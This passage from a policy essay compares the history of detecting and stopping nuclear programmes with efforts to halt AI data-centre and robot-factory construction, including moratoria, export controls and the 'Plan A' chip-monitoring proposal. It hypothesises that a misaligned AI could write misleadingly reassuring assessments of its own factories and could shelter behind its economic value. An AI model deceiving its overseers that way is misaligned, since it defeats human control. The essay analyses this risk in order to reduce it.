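The attacks also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since the attacks, and that Iran hasn't accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether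 it contains nuclear material.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a much larger war. Iran struck American bases and choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, causing a worldwide fuel crisis. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had written that the prospect of retaliation in the strait might deter an attack. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that a June memorandum called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. But fighting resumed in July, and negotiators missed their August deadline.

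The dispute over the uranium has continued. In November President Trump was considering new strikes, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium wouldn't leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In early December the foreign minister said Iran would negotiate if the Americans were sincere, Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports. Iran has no known nuclear weapon 24 years after Natanz was exposed, but nobody outside the country can say how close it is to having one.

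### How much warning there was

The dates of detection in this table are approximate, because governments usually went from suspicion to certainty over several years.

| Country | Detection | Outcome | Years between | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | December 1960 | First test, October 1964 | 4 | Fear of war, Soviet refusal, doubts that an attack would work |
| Israel | Mid-1960 | First device, about 1967 | 7 | Friendly country, civilian explanation |
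| India | Mid-1960s | First test, May 1974 | About 10 | Civilian explanation, low priority |
| Pakistan | About 1979 | Able to build a bomb, about 1987 | 8 | Needed as an ally in Afghanistan |
| North Korea | About 1982 | First test, October 2006 | 24 | Fear of war |
| Taiwan | About 1966 | Reactor shut down, 1988 | 22 | Dependence on American protection |
| South Korea | 1974 | Reprocessing plant cancelled, 1976 | 2 | Dependence on American protection |
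| Iraq | About 1976 | Reactor bombed, June 1981 | 5 | Hostile neighbour, single target |
| Libya | About 2000 | Programme renounced, December 2003 | 3 | Isolation, exposure of its suppliers |
| Syria | Early 2007 | Reactor bombed, September 2007 | Under 1 | Hostile neighbour, single target |
| Iran | August 2002 | Main plants bombed, June 2025 | 23 | Negotiations, then war |

The five countries that got the bomb did so a median of eight years after their programmes were detected. A leading-edge chip fab takes three to five years to reach full output, so governments usually had longer to stop another country's bomb than people would have to stop a new fab. More time didn't reliably lead to action. Most of the outside powers that succeeded did so within five years, while North Korea took 24 years to finish its bomb. Eleven cases are too few to establish a firm rule, but they give little support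 to the idea that people will act if construction is slow.

### When countries attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another country that didn't yet have nuclear weapons. Three things made an attack or serious consideration of one more likely: earlier violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic target, and opposed foreign policies. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the cases were well chosen.

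The study found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred countries. Records from Washington and Delhi seem to contradict this, because officials there gave those reasons for holding back. The study's definition of a case may explain part of the difference. It counts serious consideration as well as actual attacks, so it would include the United States and India even if fear stopped Kennedy and Gandhi from going ahead.

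In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, judged an attack on Iran less likely than the news suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Israel did attack the nuclear sites in 2025, but this fits their theory, since Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024. They also doubted that bombing would work against a country with many sites, some of them possibly secret. The missing uranium suggests that this doubt was reasonable.

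In a study of 16 strikes on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007, peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme modestly. Wartime strikes did less, often because the bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important plants were. Attacks worked best when the target was still far from having a bomb, which is also when they were hardest to justify under international law. Anyone who wanted to stop an AI's industry would have the same difficulty, because the best time to act comes before there is much evidence of danger.

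### Pressure short of force

Governments have many other ways to interfere. Georgia Tech describes a data set in which at least four countries captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national weapons programmes. Economic pressure is more common, but its results are easy to misread.

Nicholas Miller analysed countries from 1950 to 2000 in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). Since the late 1970s, when American threats of sanctions became credible, sanctions have mostly failed to halt programmes already under way. Miller argues that their main effect was to deter countries that depended on the United States from starting. Only countries with little to lose from sanctions went ahead, and sanctions were least able to stop them. A list of known programmes therefore makes governments look less effective than they are, because it leaves out the countries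 that were deterred.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Nuclear power gives a country skills that are useful for making weapons, but it also attracts inspectors and makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions. Fuhrmann, however, finds that foreign aid to civilian programmes makes a country more likely to pursue a bomb, especially if it later faces an international crisis. If Miller is right, a commercial industry can give outsiders some control, because its owners have customers and suppliers to lose. The same could apply to a company that builds robot factories, as long as it still needs foreign machines.

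Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) classifies countries by how they pursued nuclear weapons. Some hid their programmes, but of these only South Africa succeeded. Others were protected by a powerful state that tolerated the programme because it needed their help with something else, as the United States needed Pakistan's. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all got the bomb this way, North Korea under China's protection. A misaligned AI that made money for its owners would be in a similar position and might get further than one that hid a factory, which supports the economic reply.

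### Mistakes about Iraq, and programmes nobody saw

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly using a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War because it was so inefficient. During the war, the United States had bombed the nuclear sites it knew about, but several others escaped because it did not know that they existed or where they were.

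Twelve years later, American officials made the opposite mistake. They took Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes as evidence of a new centrifuge programme, although the tubes were for artillery rockets. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Missing the earlier programme had made officials too ready to believe in a new one. A false alarm about AI could have the reverse effect, making people less likely to believe the next warning.

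The table contains only programmes that somebody noticed, which makes detection look easier than it is. Some countries may have worked on a bomb and given up without outsiders ever finding out, and no data set can include them. Among known programmes, South Africa's came closest to staying secret. In 1977 a Soviet satellite found its test site in the Kalahari desert, and international pressure stopped the test, but South Africa went on to build six bombs. It announced them only in 1993, after dismantling them.

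### Why warning didn't lead to action

Governments lost time at different steps between noticing a nuclear programme and acting on it.

The United States saw Israel's construction but lost time deciding what it was for. The correct judgement was in writing in December 1960, but Israel's civilian explanation and the guided visits kept the question open until Israel had the bomb. Not knowing was also convenient, because a president who officially concluded that Israel was building a weapon would have had to punish a friend or explain why he wasn't doing so.

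American leaders understood at once that China was building a bomb, yet they still spent four years deciding whether to attack. They had more urgent problems in Cuba, Laos and Berlin. The harm from an attack would have been immediate and obvious, whereas the harm from a Chinese bomb was distant and disputed. Each year without an attack also gave officials more time to get used to the idea of a Chinese bomb.

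Gradual steps also made the decision harder. Iran went from fuel-grade uranium to 20 percent and then to 60, and no single increase seemed worth a war to most governments. Reagan tried to avoid this problem with Pakistan by setting a 5 percent enrichment limit in advance. The limit failed because enforcing it would have meant losing the United States' main ally against the Soviets in Afghanistan. A preset limit on AI's independence could fail in the same way if a government reached it while competing with a rival.

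The officials may have been right to hold back. China has had the bomb for over 60 years without using it, and a war to keep China from getting it could have killed huge numbers of people. Robert Johnson's prediction has held up well. So the record shows that governments tolerate dangers they think they can live with, but not what they would do about one they believed would permanently end human control.

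### What carries over to AI

Everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, because two of them had destroyed cities. No AI has taken over a country, so governments would have to act on arguments and forecasts. Governments could also still deter China after it tested its first bomb, but they would have no second chance to stop an AI takeover that had passed the point of no return.

The biggest difference between nuclear programmes and AI factories is who builds them and who profits from them. Nobody in Washington depended on the plant at Lanzhou for a salary. Foreign suppliers did profit from some nuclear programmes, as France did from Osiraq, but bomb programmes mostly cost their owners money. AI factories would make money for companies, workers and governments in the same countries that had to decide whether to stop them. The three factors that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified also suggest that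 a government would be readier to attack a hostile dictatorship's AI project than to shut down one that its own companies had built, even if both used equally misaligned AI.

A misaligned AI might write the intelligence assessment of its own factories, whereas China couldn't write Kennedy's briefing papers. The AI might do best to write something like Johnson's study, a calm and well-argued case that existing policy needs no change. Officials couldn't dismiss such a paper just because an AI wrote it, since it could be right, as Johnson's largely turned out to be.

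Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency also have a legal right to visit declared nuclear plants, while no international body has a comparable right to enter a data centre or a chip fab. The agency has missed secret plants, but a government that shuts its inspectors out of declared ones gives everyone else a reason to worry.

Factories and power plants built for AI would, however, be easier to stop than nuclear programmes in one important respect. Fear of war did more than anything else to protect the Chinese and North Korean programmes, but a government can close a factory on its own territory without risking war. It can withdraw a permit, cut off the electricity or send the police. South Africa dismantled its own bombs without a foreign army forcing it to. If both the United States and China were building automated industry, though, each could close its own plants peacefully,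 but fear of war would again protect the other's.

Taiwan and South Korea are the most encouraging cases for the window argument. Both gave way because the United States was able and willing to withhold something they couldn't replace. An AI that still needs human workers could be pressured in the same way. South Korea gave in within two years, but Taiwan made promises and kept working on its programme until a spy brought out the evidence. People who relied on this leverage would therefore need a way to check that the AI had stopped.

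## What people could do while construction is under way

The fourth premise of the window argument is that people who recognised the danger would act, and could succeed. Governments, utilities and lenders can hold up an unfinished project, and in 2026 some did. Hundreds of American towns and counties paused new data centres, and Texas, the country's largest market, stopped approving environmental permits for eight weeks. The stated reasons were mostly electricity, water and noise, and the pauses delayed only a small part of the construction.

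### Who can stop a project

In this table, "plant" means buildings, machines and chips, and "software" means the AI systems themselves.

| Means | Who holds it | How fast it works | How builders escape it | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and zoning | Towns, counties, states | Days to weeks for a pause | Build in the next county, state or country | Plant |
| Grid connection | Utilities, grid operators, regulators | At once for new connections | Generate power on site | Plant |
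| Finance and insurance | Banks, investors, insurers | Months, as companies need new money | Use their own cash or a government's | Plant |
| Export controls | A few governments, chiefly the American | Days for an order, years for a shortage of chips to hurt | Smuggle chips, use old ones, make their own | Plant or software |
| Inspection | National and local regulators | One to two years to develop monitoring equipment | Hide the site | Both |
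| Rules that keep people in plants | Legislatures, safety regulators, unions | Months to years | Move to a country without the rule | Plant |
| Agreements between states | Heads of government | Usually years | Cheat or withdraw | Both |

### Local moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary stop on new projects. Most last 6 to 12 months, which gives officials time to write permanent rules, according to mjbommar's *Moratorium Nation*. Nobody keeps an official register, so the counts differ. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports over 300 bans and moratoria since 2023, most of them from 2026. For *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, Adhikari (2026) searched local government meeting records and found 632 places that had paused construction by September.

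Voters support these restrictions. In 2026, up to November 4, they favoured tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

State governments have been more cautious. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium bill, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reports that the order pauses environmental permits for up to a year for sites of 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts can power about 25,000 AI chips, so a company could still build a site with fewer chips than that. The order also exempts applications that the state had already accepted as complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose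 a data center moratorium* (2026).

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. But local moratoria have done little to slow the projects closest to opening. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres in areas with moratoria and expected delays to only 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the rest already had their approvals, or wouldn't need the next one until the moratorium had expired.

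A pause can come late and be short, as in Memphis, where xAI built Colossus in 122 days. The city council rejected an 18-month moratorium in a 6–6 tie, and passed a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5 in October 2026, when Colossus had already been running for two years.

Developers may also respond to a ban by building in a neighbouring state with weaker rules, as the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns. That would satisfy a town that only wanted less noise, but it would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, because the data centre would still be built.

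### Texas closes two routes

A pause on grid connections is easy to impose. The utility AEP Ohio stopped connecting new data centres to its grid until July 2025. But SemiAnalysis expects on-site generators to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028, and a grid operator can't stop those data centres by refusing to connect them.

In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused grid connections for data centres during an audit, according to KRWG's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). On September 21 he also told the state's environmental regulator to halt environmental permits for data centres, which held up on-site gas generators. He wanted to find out how the data centres would affect water supplies and the grid.

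The regulator kept working on applications during the pause. Two watchdog groups found 35 steps it took in the weeks after the order, such as assigning engineers and approving stormwater plans (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The governor's office replied that the pause covered only final approvals and that the regulator had granted none. Even on the governor's reading, companies lost less time than the pause lasted, because officials kept preparing their permits.

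Texas resumed issuing permits in November, after Abbott lost his bid for re-election, as Foxhall (2026) reports in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*. The freeze might return, since his challenger, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a moratorium until the legislature passed new rules. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimated that a moratorium could stretch the freeze to almost a year. They considered a long freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast of American construction, because the state accounts for nearly 30 percent of the capacity due in 2028.

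One governor therefore needed only seven weeks and two decisions to block both ways of powering a new data centre in the largest American market, and he did so without evidence of a dangerous AI. In the window sum, the time to act can be very short. Keeping up a halt for years, through elections and lobbying, would be much harder.

### Money and insurance

The largest technology companies now need outside money to build, so lenders could insist on safety conditions. No major lender seems to have set conditions to address the risk of an AI takeover, and one lender acting alone would achieve little, since the borrower could go to another.

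Insurance could work better if the law required it. American reactor owners must carry liability insurance, so a reactor that nobody will insure can't run. A legislature could apply the same rule to automated factories. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none from AI takeovers. A payout also wouldn't help people who had permanently lost control. Insurers might still demand manual switches and regular inspections because these reduce ordinary accidents.

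### Whether some country would always say yes

Like Shulman, Binder argues that regulation could hardly stop an industrial explosion, because some country would allow it for the profits. Even if America and China both refused, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI.

The country that said yes could offer land, power and quick permits, but it would still need chips, and the most advanced ones come from a few companies that depend on ASML's machines. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that AI chip factories are easier to regulate than factories that make the anxiety drug Xanax, because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. If the American, Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments refused to supply the country, it would have to use old chips, smuggle new ones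 or buy from China.

Binder's argument is therefore strongest if the willing country is America or China. For the rest of the world, the concentration of chipmaking means that perhaps half a dozen governments would have to agree, rather than nearly 200, but those few include the ones whose companies profit most from the boom. The concentration also restricts robots less than data centres, because robots' gears and motors don't need cleanrooms, and an AI in one country could run robots in another.

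The United States has already tried to use this power. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required cloud companies that wanted a general licence to build abroad to report regularly on where their advanced chips were. The framework's main purpose was to keep America ahead of China. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

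### Inspectors and human workers

Local officials can already enter a data centre or factory to check its wiring and fire exits. They could also check for a manual power switch without knowing anything about AI. Finding out what the chips are computing is much harder.

Unions have sometimes kept people in jobs that machines could do. A 2025 contract for dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts bars fully automated terminals until 2030. The dockworkers wanted to protect their jobs, but a rule like this would also keep an AI dependent on people. They won the ban because they could stop work at ports that already relied on them. A new robot factory has no such workforce, so a legislature would have to impose the rule, preferably before the factory opened. Companies could then build in a country without such a rule.

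### Measures that act on software

The most forceful American intervention of 2026 targeted AI models rather than construction. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). One was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days earlier. Binder says its hacking ability worried the government. Anthropic restored both models on July 1. The government had shown that it could take a leading AI off the market almost immediately, but the order left the chips that ran it in place.

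Some people inside the industry want a slower pace. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would provide a means of slowing down, but the letter itself doesn't slow development.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause but calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under his proposals, governments could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures all concern software, so companies could go on building data centres during the wait.

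Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project expects a six-week delay at one company to postpone dangerous capabilities very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model estimates a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The effect is small because competitors carry on and the company's own smaller-scale research continues. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks this would probably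 require an international agreement, since America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

Unlike a ban on factories, software measures can prevent a takeover that needs no construction. But if people delay only the software, the AI that eventually arrives will have more hardware to use. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, or nearly six gigawatts every six weeks.

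### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for controlling both is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes a scenario the group recommends, unlike the group's earlier *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. In *Plan A*, America and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains how the two countries would control AI hardware. They would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check. They would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of all AI chips. Both countries would move these chips into licensed data centres called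 "whitesites", where each could inspect the other's sites and monitor what the chips were doing. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, so governments that wanted to use it during a four-year construction project would have to start early.

Monitoring would cost little by the industry's standards. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

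The missing 1.5 percent of the 20 million chips that companies had shipped by late 2025 would be 300,000 chips, three times as many as Colossus had when it opened. The group calculates that a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander admits that the agreement would stop working if dangerous AI ever required only a university's hardware. Plan A might make that happen sooner, because it requires AI companies to publish their research, including any methods that get more out of each chip.

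Plan A would let physical construction continue. AI would advance to the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s and then pause there, while the number of AIs kept growing. Countries would limit growth to one doubling a year through tradable allowances for computing power, and would also restrict robot production. AI-assisted industry would stay in special economic zones that all the parties could monitor, partly to keep a gap in growth between countries from becoming a military threat.

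Binder expects a fully automated economy using existing methods to double about once a year, so Plan A's limit of one doubling a year would mainly prevent even faster growth. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans would have jobs. The plan therefore gives up most of the protection people get from an AI's dependence on their work. It relies instead on keeping AI weak enough to control, inside guarded data centres, until researchers have aligned it.

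Kokotajlo also wants the slowdown to be reversible. If the agreement collapsed, countries would destroy the data centres they had built since it began, so that nobody could use the extra computing power to race ahead. After five annual doublings, those data centres would hold 97 percent of the world's computing power, and governments would have to destroy them during a crisis, when each side would most want to keep its own.

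### Objections to Plan A

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the critic Dave Friedman argues that neither China nor America has the kind of government that Plan A requires. A state, he says, can be very good at one task and poor at another. China can finance infrastructure and direct its companies, but it is much less suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of work linked to its military. America has stronger courts and more private expertise, but it is less able to direct companies quickly. Plan A requires each country to have the other's strengths as well. Friedman's objection would hold even if the monitoring equipment worked perfectly, because governments would still have to let inspectors in.

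A reader of the group's announcement doubted the plan's assumption that political leaders will regard AI development and competition with China as one issue by 2028. The reader thought a frightened government might prefer a simpler policy, such as taking over the AI companies. That would give it control of American data centres but no way to check China's.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at only 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it did. He still considers every alternative worse. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would at least let America start without waiting for China.

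### The rising cost of waiting

Projects become harder to stop as they near completion. Barkin and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the data-centre capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states was under construction by November 2026, while most of the capacity due nationwide in 2028 hadn't been started. A new permit rule in late 2026 would therefore mostly affect data centres that open in 2028 or later. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that companies signed $1.3 trillion of data-centre leases between January and mid-October 2026. Each lease gives a landlord, and usually a bank, a reason to want the project finished.

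Stopping a plant does even more harm once it is running. If a robot factory is stopped before it is finished, its investors lose money and its builders lose their jobs. Five years later, the factory might supply parts to hospitals and power stations, and its taxes might pay people's pensions.

If halting an automated industry costs more as the industry grows, a government that waits will need a higher probability of a takeover to justify a halt. Suppose a halt would certainly prevent a takeover. It is then worthwhile if the probability of a takeover is greater than the cost of the halt divided by the cost of the takeover. A government that considers a takeover 20 times as costly as a halt should therefore act once the probability passes 5 percent. If the industry and the cost of halting it then double every year, the required probability rises to 10 percent after one year, 40 percent after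 three and 80 percent after four. After five years, the halt would cost more than the takeover, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if a takeover were certain.

To raise their estimate of the chance that a takeover is coming from 5 percent to 80 percent, officials would need evidence that is 76 times as likely to appear if one is coming as if it isn't. Construction alone can't provide that evidence. In this example, spending years waiting for better evidence makes people less likely to act on it.

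A permanent loss of human control would be far worse than 20 times the cost of a halt, so a government that took the danger seriously should be willing to act on much weaker evidence, even late. But the nuclear record suggests that leaders give more weight to immediate costs than to distant, disputed dangers, so in practice they may behave as if *L* were small.

People who act early have to rely on the weakest evidence. If capable robots are still decades away, as Lee expects, a halt now would deprive people of useful computing power and might leave voters unwilling to support another. Early measures are therefore more likely to last if people can tolerate them even when the alarm is false. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about conditions on data centres than about pauses, because developers can meet the conditions and keep building. A state could likewise make manual power switches,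 access for inspectors and a minimum number of human workers conditions of a factory's first permit. These would add little to the builder's costs while the factory was still being designed, and would give people a practical way to shut it down later.
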